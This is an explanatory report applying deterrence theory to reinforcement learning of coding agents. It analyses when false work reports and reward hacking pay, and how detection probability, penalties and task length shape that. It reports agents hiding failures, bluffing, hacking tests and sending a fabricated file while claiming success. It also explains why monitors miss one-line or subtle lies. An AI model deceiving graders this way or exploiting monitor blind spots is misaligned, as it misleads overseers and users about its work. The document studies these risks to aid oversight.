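# Detection probability, detection delay and the incentive to deceive in long-horizon reinforcement learning

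## Reinforcement learning on long tasks and the theory of deterrence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and an update to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) makes high-scoring behavior more likely. AI companies use this method to turn language models into agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a file editor and a command line. A single attempt at a software task may take hundreds of steps. Few people will read all of them, so whoever rates the attempt tends to rely on the agent's own summary. If a false summary earns a good score, the update strengthens it just as it strengthens good code.

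Deterrence theory comes from the study of crime. It treats an offence as a choice with a gain and a possible loss, and concerns how likely, harsh and swift punishment must be before the offence is no longer worthwhile. The theory also applies to training, where the offence is a false report and the punishment is lost reward. It fits imperfectly because it was developed for people who can anticipate punishment.

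### One episode of a coding task

Suppose a developer is training a model to repair software. A program that imports customer records loses some of them whenever the connection drops halfway, and the model receives the code and a complaint about the lost records. It finds the import routine, edits it, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again. After 240 steps it stops and writes a report stating that interrupted imports now resume without loss.

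The *policy* is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the first action to the final score. Its *trajectory* is the full record of the model's actions and the responses it received. The *grader* produces the score, and can be a hidden set of tests, a second language model that reads the report, a person, or a combination of these.

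The total reward credited to an episode is its *return*. Some methods multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 240 steps away keeps about 9% of its value. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on command-line tasks of up to 300 or more tool calls and set γ to 1. The agent received a single score at the end, based on how many checks the finished work passed, and with no discounting that score counted in full for every earlier step.

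The *advantage* of an attempt is how much better or worse it scored than expected, and it determines how strongly the update reinforces or suppresses what the model wrote. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to calculate it. The model makes eight attempts at the same bug, and tests give each repair a 1 or a 0. The trainer subtracts the mean of the other seven scores from each score, then divides by their spread, which changes the size of the result but not its sign. All the text the model produced in an attempt receives the same advantage. In *T1*, the model makes only one attempt per task, so a second network, the critic, predicts the final score from the trajectory so far, and this prediction replaces the mean.

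Suppose three of the eight attempts at the import bug score 1 and five score 0. Before the division, each attempt that scores 1 has an advantage of 1 − 2/7, about +0.71, and each attempt that scores 0 has an advantage of 0 − 3/7, about −0.43. Suppose also that one of the three high-scoring attempts never fixed the bug, but its report claimed it did and the grader believed the claim. The false sentences in that report get +0.71, the same as the two real repairs. Another attempt got just as far but scored 0, and its report admitted that imports still lose records. Every word of that admission gets −0.43. If a check had exposed the false report and cut that attempt's score to 0, its advantage would have been −0.29.

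Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. These agents were working for users rather than in training, so the figures do not estimate how many false reports a grader would accept. They do support the paper's warning that an evaluator that credits stated success may reward the report rather than the work.

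Developers have two main ways to catch such a report before it earns any reward. A *monitor* is an automatic detector that reads outputs, reasoning or the model's internal activations and flags misbehaviour. For example, FaithDetector, built by Yang, He and colleagues, compares each claim in a report with the trajectory that came before. A monitor's quality depends on its true positive rate (the share of deceptive cases it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of honest cases it flags by mistake). An *audit* is more reliable than a monitor, but too slow and expensive to run on every episode. In an audit, an engineer might run the repaired program, pull the network cable halfway through an import and count the records.

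### Deception, reward hacking and honest error

Deception here means output that leads the grader or user to believe something false, whatever happens inside the model. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. *Deviant Machines*, by the criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), makes much the same distinction, in which reward hacking exploits the training or evaluation signal and deception induces false beliefs.

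Reward hacking and deception can each occur without the other. An agent that rewrites a failing test so that it passes, and says so in its report, has hacked the reward without deceiving anyone. *Truthgate* (2026) separates the two behaviours with small coding tasks that include a contradictory test, so that no legitimate repair can pass everything. When an agent submits the work as "done" despite its own evidence of failure, the study checks whether the report hides or discloses that evidence. In a pilot of 36 runs, a small model never hid a failure. Under one version of the instructions, it declared the work done in 4 of 12 runs and disclosed the problem each time. Because the pilot tested only one small model on tasks of at most 16 steps, it shows little more than that the behaviours can occur separately. It is also easy to construct a case of deception without reward hacking. If tests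 alone set the score, a false sentence in the report can deceive the reader but cannot raise the score. Usage varies, however, and the benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026) lists deception as one of five forms of reward hacking.

Honest error is harder to distinguish from deception. In one conversation that Yang, He and colleagues describe, an agent reported that its change ensured certain database tables would exist, but its routine discarded every database command because each block of them began with a comment. The user found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. The false report could have been deception or a mistake. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable test, which is to look at the information the agent had. The benchmark supplies the relevant facts, such as a tool message stating that a file does not exist, and a judge then checks whether the agent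 claims to have downloaded the file anyway.

In the case of the import bug, reporting "no loss" after a test showed loss is deception, while reporting it because a faulty test passed is an honest error. The trajectory usually shows which happened, so no one has to guess what the model was thinking. An uncaught error receives the same reward as an uncaught deception, so the update treats them alike, but the difference matters to whoever decides what to penalise.

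### Certainty, severity and celerity

The US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), defines deterrence as the crime-preventing effect of the threat of punishment. The underlying theory is that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of crime. The idea goes back to the Enlightenment, when the Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in *Essay on Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that a punishment is sufficient when its harm exceeds the good the offender expects from the crime. He thought this calculation should include the certainty of the punishment and the loss of the expected gain. He considered any harsher punishment superfluous, "and therefore tyrannical".

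The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham turned this into rules in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He held that the punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence. Because punishment is usually less certain and less immediate than profit, it must be more severe to compensate. For habitual offences that are rarely detected, such as coinage fraud, he added that the penalty for the one detected offence must also cover the profit from the others that probably went undetected. The economist Gary Becker made the trade-off exact in 1968.

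Criminologists call the three properties certainty, severity and *celerity* (swiftness), and each has a counterpart in training. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (2019) illustrates them with an offender who faces a 10% chance of arrest, a choice between a $200 fine and six hours in jail, and a one-day wait before the punishment.

Certainty corresponds to the *detection probability*, p, which is the chance that a check takes place multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If a monitor checks half of the import episodes and detects 60% of the false reports in them, p is 0.3.

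Severity corresponds to the *penalty*, S, the reward that the policy loses when a deception is detected. The trainer may only take back the undeserved credit, or it may deduct more. Liufu and colleagues apply a heavy penalty to a different fault, malformed tool calls. The trainer overwrites the advantage of the malformed text with −5, several times the size of any advantage in the import example. Multiplying p by S gives the *expected penalty*, the average reward lost per deceptive attempt.

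Celerity corresponds to the *detection delay*, the time between the deceptive act and its discovery, measured in steps, training updates or calendar time. The −5 penalty for a malformed call is about as swift as a penalty can be, because software detects the error automatically and the penalty applies directly to the text at fault. If an audit exposes the false import report three weeks later, the update that rewarded it has already happened. Beccaria favoured prompt punishment partly because a short interval strengthens the association between crime and punishment in people's minds. His reasoning is arguably closer to reinforcement learning than Bentham's model of a calculating offender is, since a training method also has to connect a penalty with the act that incurred it.

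### Threats and penalties that actually fall

Deterrence works on people through what they expect. NIJ attributes much of the effect of policing to perception, since the sight of an officer changes conduct even without an arrest. Training doesn't work through expectations by default, because the update is computed from the scores of episodes that took place. If a developer plans to deduct ten points for every false report but the monitor never flags one, the weights end up the same as they would have without the plan. A penalty that is applied, however, can make false reports rarer even in a policy that has no representation of penalties, monitors or the future.

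Applied to training, an "incentive to deceive" means only that the training signal raises the probability of deceptive output. The model need not reason about reward.

*The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* distinguishes specific deterrence, the effect of a punishment on the person who receives it, from general deterrence, the effect of the threat on everyone else. Training looks more like specific deterrence, but with only one offender, since the policy that wrote the penalised report also writes every later attempt.

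A punishment that changes nothing in the model may have little effect. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) ran a simulated society of language-model agents with rules and sanctions. In one of its studies, the agents could read their sanctions, but a single agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 and kept offending. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's instructions asked it to create conflict, so the case is somewhat biased toward reoffending.

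Lemieux and Abouzeid reach a similar conclusion from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke rules during training or evaluation. Classical deterrence requires the offender to anticipate the sanction, and they find nothing corresponding to this in the incidents. They accept that training penalties change behaviour, but say nobody has shown that this happens through the same causal mechanism that leads people to avoid punishment. The calculation of gain, probability and penalty also applies to training, but any claim that rests on human fear or impatience needs separate evidence.

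### Reward as selection and reward as goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training a model on reward does not imply that the model wants reward and will deceive to get it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, and those were probably about rubbish, not the button. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly care about other things. On this view, rewarding a successful false report about the import bug might strengthen something as narrow as a habit of closing with a confident assurance.

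Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which the coding examples above also use. The essay leaves open what changes when training starts from a language model. This matters because the model's pretraining data includes text about graders and rewards, so reasoning about them can appear early in reinforcement learning and be reinforced like any other behavior.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, show why scores alone cannot reveal what motivates an agent. For example, a coding agent's reward might add up the tests it passes and a rating from another model. An agent that wants reward can reach the top score, but so can one that wants something else and treats a high score as the way to gain influence once deployed, or one with a collection of narrow habits. These agents may behave identically in training but, as the follow-up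 post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, very differently afterwards.

The payoff analysis still holds in a reduced form. Whichever of these motives a model has, a developer who knows what the grader credits and what the checks catch can predict which reports the update will strengthen. The analysis does not predict what the model will do where no grader operates. It also does not guarantee that training finds the highest-reward behaviour, because an update can reinforce a false report only after the policy has produced one. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without some reward hacks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

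Recent evidence suggests that some models come to act on beliefs about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They trained separate copies of each checkpoint on two sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty; the other swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Copies of a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when trained on documents in which the grader favoured completion, and 9% when trained on those in which it favoured honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

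This evidence comes from one family of models with planted beliefs, and the size of the trend varied from test to test. It also concerns reward-seeking, which is distinct from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* notes that a model can skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without considering a grader, and that a model that tracks the grader closely can behave well. But the late checkpoint changed its behavior because of what it had come to believe about the grader, before it received any score on the task. A threat could therefore deter a model like that before any penalty is applied, which makes the human theory of deterrence more than an analogy.

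## When undetected deception pays

The threat of a penalty and a penalty actually imposed affect a model in different ways, but both effects depend on how much the model gains from a false report compared with what it risks. Becker (1968) gave that comparison its standard form in *Crime and Punishment*.

In Becker's model, a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. Offenders need no special motives, because what sets them apart is their benefits and costs. Let Y be the gain from an offence, f the punishment converted into money, and p the chance of conviction. The expected utility of the offence is then

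p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y),

where U is the utility the person gets from a given amount. For someone who is neutral about risk, comparing offences comes down to comparing Y − pf, so only the product of p and f matters. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 deters such a person exactly as much as a 50% chance of losing $200. Someone who likes risk responds more to a change in p than to an equal percentage change in f, and someone who dislikes risk does the opposite. Becker noted the common view among judges that certainty deters more than severity, and inferred that offenders must, on balance, like risk.

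Becker also used the model to find the policy that minimises society's total loss from crime and from spending on police, courts and prisons, and that policy tolerates some offences. He showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, society loses least by lowering the probability of conviction, p, almost to zero and raising the punishment, f, to keep pf constant, because convictions cost money to obtain.

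Training is close to the risk-neutral case. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which an easy-to-run check scores every attempt and a reliable check audits some of those that pass. It proves that when the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, the expected update depends on the audits only through the chance of an audit times the reward lost by failing one. This product is the equivalent of Becker's pf. The result no longer holds exactly if the trainer also divides by the spread of the scores, as many do, and very large penalties cause other problems. For moderate penalties, average reward is a sensible starting point.

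### Cheating instead of trying

In the import bug example, suppose a result the grader accepts earns a reward of 1, a caught deception earns −S, and an admitted failure earns a, between 0 and 1. Honest work succeeds with probability h.

A policy that skips the repair and reports success earns 1 with probability 1 − p and −S with probability p, which averages 1 − p(1 + S). A policy that tries, and reports truthfully either way, averages h + (1 − h)a. Cheating pays when the first quantity is larger, which rearranges to

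p < (1 − h)(1 − a) / (1 + S).

The right-hand side is the *break-even detection probability*. If caught deceptions and admitted failures both earn 0, it equals 1 − h. A detection probability of 10% is then enough to remove the advantage of cheating on a bug that the model repairs 90% of the time, but 80% is needed for a bug that it repairs 20% of the time. Hard tasks therefore need a much higher detection probability than easy ones, and that level is harder to reach if p also falls as tasks get longer.

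Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran the closest direct test of such a threshold. In one of their tasks, a model reads a Python function and states whether it is correct. To report a bug, the model must supply an input on which the function fails, which software then verifies. The verdict "correct" earns a fixed reward b without any check, so the model can bluff by calling a buggy function correct and still receive b. A verified bug report earns r. If the model finds a failing input with probability h, searching for one has a higher expected reward than bluffing when h·r exceeds b.

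Here a bluff is never caught but earns less than an honest success, and the averages work the same way. In one set of runs on logic puzzles, a bluff earned about 72% of the reward for a verified answer. A lie that earns the full reward unless a check catches it would average the same if it were caught 28% of the time, with S = 0. The 3-billion-parameter model in these runs started with a success rate of 66%, which puts the break-even catch rate at 34%, so bluffing should have earned more than honesty. In all three runs honesty fell sharply, and the model ended up giving the honest verdict on only 20–47% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. Extra training on verified answers then raised the starting success rate to 77%, which lowers the break-even rate to 23%. With the same rewards, all three runs from this improved model ended 78–82% honest. The extra training had also settled how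 the model answered the other puzzles, so the success rate may not explain the whole difference.

Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started above the predicted threshold collapsed into bluffing. The prediction was less accurate below the threshold, where some runs stayed honest even though bluffing earned slightly more reward at the start. For the two code models, the experiments located the threshold only loosely. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and answered short questions, so applying the result to tasks that take several hours is an extrapolation.

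### Hiding a failure that has already happened

Now suppose the model has tried, the test still loses records, and only the report remains to be written. The chance of success no longer matters, because the attempt is over. Admitting the failure earns a. Claiming success averages 1 − p(1 + S), as before. The false claim pays when

p < (1 − a) / (1 + S).

With S = 0 and a = 0, the right-hand side is 1, so giving a caught deception zero reward deters deception only if detection is certain. The model has already lost the reward for success, so it loses nothing by telling a lie that might fail. In the import example, the exposed false report and the honest admission would have ended with the same advantage, −0.29.

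| Penalty S | Reward for admitted failure a | Break-even p, cheating at h = 0.9 | Break-even p, cheating at h = 0.2 | Break-even p, hiding a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 7% | 56% | 70% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.5% | 28% | 35% |
| 4 | 0 | 2% | 16% | 20% |

Hiding a failure has the higher threshold in every row, so detection that deters cheating from the start may not deter a policy from trying first and lying only if it fails. With h = 0.9, p = 0.15, and no reward for caught deceptions or admissions, honest work averages 0.9 and cheating from the start averages 0.85, but trying first and hiding the failures averages 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.85, or 0.985. A developer who compared only the first two might wrongly conclude that 15% detection is enough. Trying first and hiding the failures always does at least as well as cheating from the start,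 unless work itself reduces reward, for example through a penalty for each step.

The success rate still determines how often an attempt ends with a failure to hide, which is one time in ten at h = 0.9 and eight in ten at h = 0.2. It also affects how strongly training reinforces a successful lie. A false report has an advantage of +1 if it is the only accepted attempt in a group of eight, but only +0.14 if six of the other seven attempts also scored 1. Tasks with lower success rates therefore produce more lies, and training reinforces each successful one more strongly, although the detection probability needed to make lying unprofitable is the same.

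Experiments by Li and colleagues fit this arithmetic fairly well, though they studied reward hacking in code, not false reports. A model wrote solutions to programming problems and could fool the first check by supplying its own test function. At the start, about a quarter of attempts did this. In three runs, a reliable check then examined every attempt that passed, and each caught hack received the ordinary reward for failure, which corresponds to S = 0. Although detection was certain, hacks still made up 21%, 1% and 8% of attempts over the last ten of 40 training steps. This is expected at exact break-even, where a hack and an honest failure earn the same reward and only competition from correct solutions makes hacks less frequent. With a penalty as large as the lost gain (S = 1), hacks disappeared.

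The formula also fit the results for partial detection. At S = 1, it requires p above 50% to deter hacking. When Li and colleagues kept that penalty but audited a random 33% of passing attempts, late hacking was 46–56%, about the same as the 53% in a run with no audits. Auditing the same share eliminated hacking when the researchers targeted the groups with the fewest passes, so average p alone does not determine whether hacking persists.

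### Raising the penalty as detection falls

Rearranging the condition for hiding a failure gives the penalty S that a developer needs. Deception is no longer worthwhile once 1 + S, the total loss from being caught, exceeds (1 − a)/p. This loss is the reward of 1 that the lie would have earned plus the penalty. If the detection probability p halves, the loss needed to deter deception doubles. At p = 0.1 and a = 0, S must exceed 9.

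This is Bentham's rule in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". His separate rule of punishing habitual offenders for their undetected offences as well gives the same penalty here. At 10% detection, nine lies go undetected for each one caught, and a penalty of 9 cancels the reward from those nine. A developer who applied both rules would penalize the same undetected lies twice.

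Another of Bentham's rules is that when a person can choose between two offences, the punishment for the greater one should be heavy enough to make the lesser one preferable. A training setup breaks this rule if it gives 0 for an admitted failure to make a repair and 0 for a caught lie about it. A developer can fix this by raising either the penalty for a caught lie, S, or the reward for admitted failure, a. Raising a lowers the break-even probability without a heavier penalty, but the developer must then make sure that the model does not claim failure to avoid the work.

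Saunders quoted Bentham's rule on certainty in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* (May 2017) and proposed applying it to AI. The problem was how to score an agent when the overseer cannot examine everything relevant. For example, an agent writes a critical essay using a large library, and the overseer can read only a few of the books. The overseer picks some at random and compares them with the essay. If the essay copies one of them, the agent receives a penalty inversely proportional to the chance that the book would be picked. The expected reward for knowingly plagiarizing is then negative, however small that chance is.

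The proposal needs a good estimate of the detection probability. Saunders said it was unrealistic to know this exactly and suggested using a lower bound, which errs towards a larger penalty. The proposal also works poorly when the agent is unsure whether it has committed an offence. An agent that fears copying someone by accident might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because fewer books in the library could resemble its essay. An uncertain agent also gains by choosing work where any offence would be hard to detect, which is close to the opposite of what the overseer wants.

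Li and colleagues tested a modern version of the inverse scaling on number puzzles that a model could cheat by rewriting the target. They audited a random 28% of passing attempts and divided the reward deduction by 0.28. This amounts to S of about 6.1 and gives hacks the same average reward as certain detection with S = 1. Late hacking fell below 1% in all three runs. It stayed at 15% in the single run with a break-even deduction, which lowered a hack's average reward only to that of a failure. The inverse scaling therefore worked, but it had a drawback that average reward does not capture. The resulting models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models from the researchers' own method, which targeted its audits and used the smaller penalty.

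### When no check can succeed

If p is 0, then however large the penalty S is, hiding a failure pays whenever an admission earns less than an accepted result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a situation of this kind in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of attempts and the policy trains on a reward function inferred from their choices.

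In their model, the agent sees the full state of its environment, but the human evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to choose the trajectory with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF does not account for this partial view. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore infers each trajectory's *apparent* return, and its optimal policy is the one that looks best to the evaluator on average.

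In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. It can add an instruction that discards error messages. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator assigns some probability to the agent having tried, failed and hidden the error, and the rest to it never having tried. If the first probability is low enough, hiding errors becomes the best policy under RLHF. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the calculation predicted. Hidden errors are never exposed in this example, so only the evaluator's suspicion restrains the agent. That suspicion lowers the reward for every log with nothing about CUDA, even if the agent never tried to install it.

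Too much suspicion can also cause problems. In a second example, a successful installation of NumPy, a numerical library, produces no message by default. If the evaluator is too suspicious of silent logs, the agent learns to print long logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues call the two failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. Both definitions compare a policy with one that is optimal by true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it makes the evaluator overestimate its return by more on average and has a higher apparent return. It shows overjustification if it makes the evaluator underestimate its return by less on average but has a lower true return. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author, illustrated the difference to Filan with a child who has to clean the house. The child shows deceptive inflation by sweeping dirt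 under the couch, and overjustification by carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it. Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions, because trial and error can produce both behaviours without any intent.

The main theorem covers cases in which the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose one policy is optimal only by apparent return and another only by true return. Then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the second, so the difference between its apparent and true returns is larger. That difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can be larger only if the overestimate is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate is lower, which is overjustification.

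The theorem does not establish that every evaluator with a partial view will train a deceptive agent, since the policy that looks best is sometimes also the best one. Filan suggested that overjustification may be worth its drawbacks to a developer who worries about hidden misbehaviour and wants to stay informed. Better modelling of the evaluator can also help. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs, it found the optimal policy in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had not. But those were toy problems with a simulated evaluator, and nobody has an exact description of what a real one believes.

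### Assumptions behind the formula

The break-even formula uses the same fixed p for every lie, but a check may catch all the crude lies and none of the subtle ones. If the policy produces equal numbers of each, p averages 50%, but it is 0 for the subtle lies, so training will strengthen them. The average then falls as the policy produces more of them.

It also assumes that the check never flags honest work. If the check wrongly treats an honest success as deception with probability q, the honest policy loses hq(1 + S) on average, and the break-even probability for cheating instead of trying rises by hq. With h = 0.9, S = 0 and a = 0, setting q = 0.1 raises it from 10% to 19%. Li and colleagues assumed an audit whose errors do not depend on the policy, and warned that training against an audit with blind spots would push the policy towards them.

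A less obvious assumption is that rewards on one kind of task don't affect behaviour on other kinds. It can fail because all tasks share the same weights. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the average reward for an honest attempt to find a bug at three times the reward for bluffing, their two code models reported more of the real bugs. But by the end of training, this reward had also led the models to call about half of the *correct* programs buggy.

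Finally, the formula compares averages, but a training update can use only what the policy actually produces. If 1% of reports are false and checks catch 1% of those, a lie is caught about once in 10,000 episodes, which may be too rare for the penalties to teach the policy much. One commenter on *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposed showing the learner generated examples of plagiarism with the penalties attached, so that it would not have to encounter them by chance.

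Honest behaviour can vanish for the same reason. In Bottman and Oblomkov's runs just below the threshold, bluffs crowded out honest attempts at first, but the remaining attempts became more accurate because only valid ones earned reward. On one set of puzzles the success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which was high enough for honest attempts to earn more than bluffs, and all four runs recovered. In a control, the trainer rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no reward for improving. All nine control runs below the threshold collapsed. For a run to recover, accuracy has to improve before honest attempts almost disappear, because after that the update has none left to reward.

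## How longer tasks change the chance of being caught

The break-even formula takes the detection probability, p, as given, but p depends partly on how long the task is. Extra steps can raise p because a model has to maintain some lies across steps and may slip at any of them. They can also lower p because a long record takes more work to read and triggers more false alarms, which encourage developers to use less sensitive monitors.

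### Lies that need upkeep

Suppose the model repairing the import routine claims at step 40 that interrupted imports now resume without loss, then spends another 200 steps on features that depend on the repair. Its tests keep showing too few records, so it has to explain away each shortfall or alter the numbers. If a monitor has a 0.5% chance of catching the lie at each of those steps, the chance that it misses all 200 times is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The lie is therefore caught 63% of the time. With a chance r per step and n deceptive steps, the cumulative detection probability is

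1 − (1 − r)^n.

At r = 0.5%, it reaches 90% after 460 deceptive steps.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, observed deceptions of this kind when they gave 11 models a series of 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, with another language model as supervisor. In what they call "chains of deception", a model drifted from its instructions and, unless the supervisor corrected it, eventually made information up. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, kept leaving out an identifier that the supervisor wanted in its citations. It then claimed to have adopted the requirement but still cited incorrectly, so each new citation gave the supervisor another chance to notice the deception.

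A lie can also be a single sentence in the final report that nothing else depends on, such as "I tested this with a dropped connection". The monitor then has one chance to catch it, and p stays at 0.5% whether the trajectory has 20 steps or 2,000. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from its benchmark of simulated everyday tasks. An agent had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. This run got a higher task-completion score than one in which another agent admitted the problem. A monitor can detect the false report only by comparing it with earlier tool output.

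Training reinforces lies that checks miss, so longer tasks could shift the policy towards one-line lies, even as checks catch a larger share of elaborate deceptions.

### When a monitor keeps missing the same lie

The 63% figure assumes that misses are independent, meaning that missing the lie at step 50 doesn't change the chance of missing it at step 51. But whatever makes a lie hard to spot at one step often makes it hard to spot at the next.

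Suppose the monitor can detect only one lie in ten, and catches those at a rate of 5% per step. Its average rate across all lies is still 0.5% per step. Over 200 steps it catches nearly all the lies it can detect and none of the others, so the cumulative probability is about 10%, compared with 63% if every lie had the same 0.5% rate. If the result at the first step were repeated at every later step, the probability would stay at 0.5%. For a given average rate, any variation in the rate between lies lowers the cumulative probability, because many of the extra checks cover lies that the monitor would have caught anyway.

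Rereading the same record adds little information. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), language models rated agents' visible actions for suspicion on a scale of 1 to 10. Ratings of the same trajectory varied little between repeats, compared with the noise from the choice of trajectories. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested the extreme case of transcripts that gave a monitor no information about what it had to detect. Accuracy stayed at chance level, between 49.6% and 50.3%, at every length from 2 to 64 turns.

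Adding different monitors helps, but less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli expressed the overlap as an effective number of votes,

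k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6 votes.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, the same calculation showed that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from another family helps more than adding a new prompt for the same model. More capable monitors may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among individually accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer. Comparing the judges' scores also does not reveal an error they all make. *Decomposing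 and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that even a search for contradictions fails when the shared error is internally consistent.

These studies compared judges on individual items, not one monitor's misses at successive steps of a trajectory. Kohli's formula also describes the reliability of a vote, so its result cannot replace n in the cumulative formula. The evidence suggests that misses should not be assumed independent by default, but it does not give a corrected figure for a 200-step lie.

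### False alarms over thousands of steps

False alarms accumulate as detections do. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of honest steps, independently of one another, it flags at least one step in 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86%, of honest runs with 2,000 steps. If the errors cluster in certain runs, the share is lower.

A monitor that flagged 0.1% of steps at random would flag 86% of 2,000-step runs, whether honest or deceptive. Its catch rate would be misleading because it could not recognise deception, and a developer who penalised every flagged run would take away most of the reward for honest work. To flag only 5% of honest runs of this length, a monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.0026% per step, or one false alarm in 39,000 steps.

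The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold for a flag, but this also lets more deception through. Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off with a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They replayed agents' runs through an open model and trained the probe to detect explicit false claims. It separated deceptive from honest runs well overall, but its catch rate depended heavily on the threshold. The first two columns of the table below are their measurements. The other two apply the cumulative formula to runs of 16 turns (the average in their benchmark) and 200 turns, assuming false alarms are independent.

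| False positive rate per turn | Deceptive runs caught | Honest 16-turn runs flagged | Honest 200-turn runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 15% | 87% |
| 2% | 57% | 28% | 98% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% | Over 99.9% |

At 16 turns, a developer could tolerate the 2% setting if a flag led to an audit rather than directly to a penalty. At 200 turns, even the strictest setting would send most honest runs to audit. However, the catch rates come from only 37 deceptive runs, and they might be higher in longer runs if the deception continued for more turns.

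Accumulating evidence across steps works better than a stricter threshold alone. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, start with a verifier, a model that scores a run after each step. They then calculate the ratio

M_t = (probability of the scores up to step t in failed runs) / (probability of the same scores in successful runs).

An alarm goes off if the ratio ever passes a threshold. If the probabilities are exact, a threshold of 1/α guarantees that at most a fraction α of successful runs trigger an alarm, however long they last. To limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs, the threshold is 20. In practice the probabilities are estimates, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold using the highest ratios reached in a sample of successful runs.

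The ratio method was tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, with a false-alarm limit of 40%. It caught 78% of failed runs and flagged 31% of successful ones. An alarm based on the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failed runs but flagged 60% of successful ones. A stricter threshold on the same scores reduced false alarms to 12% and detection to 36%. The test measured detection of wrong answers, not deception, and the ratio method needs labelled examples of both successful and failed runs. Applying it during training would be harder, because the policy keeps changing and old examples may stop resembling its current behaviour.

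### The cost of reading a long record

A 2,000-step trajectory with 500 tokens (words or parts of words) per step contains a million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read it. At $5 per million tokens, a language model could read it once for $5. But a monitor that reread the record so far after every step would process about a billion tokens and cost around $5,000, before any discount for repeated text.

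*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software projects with time limits of two to ten hours, gives the $5 rate as the list price for Claude Opus 4.8. Runs on the benchmark used 27.2 million tokens on average, and the longest used 877 million. Most of these tokens were earlier context that the software sent back to the model at every call. The models' own output made up about 0.5% of the total, so a monitor that reads each new item once has far fewer tokens to process than these totals. It still has to read the tool outputs, because they contain the evidence against a false report.

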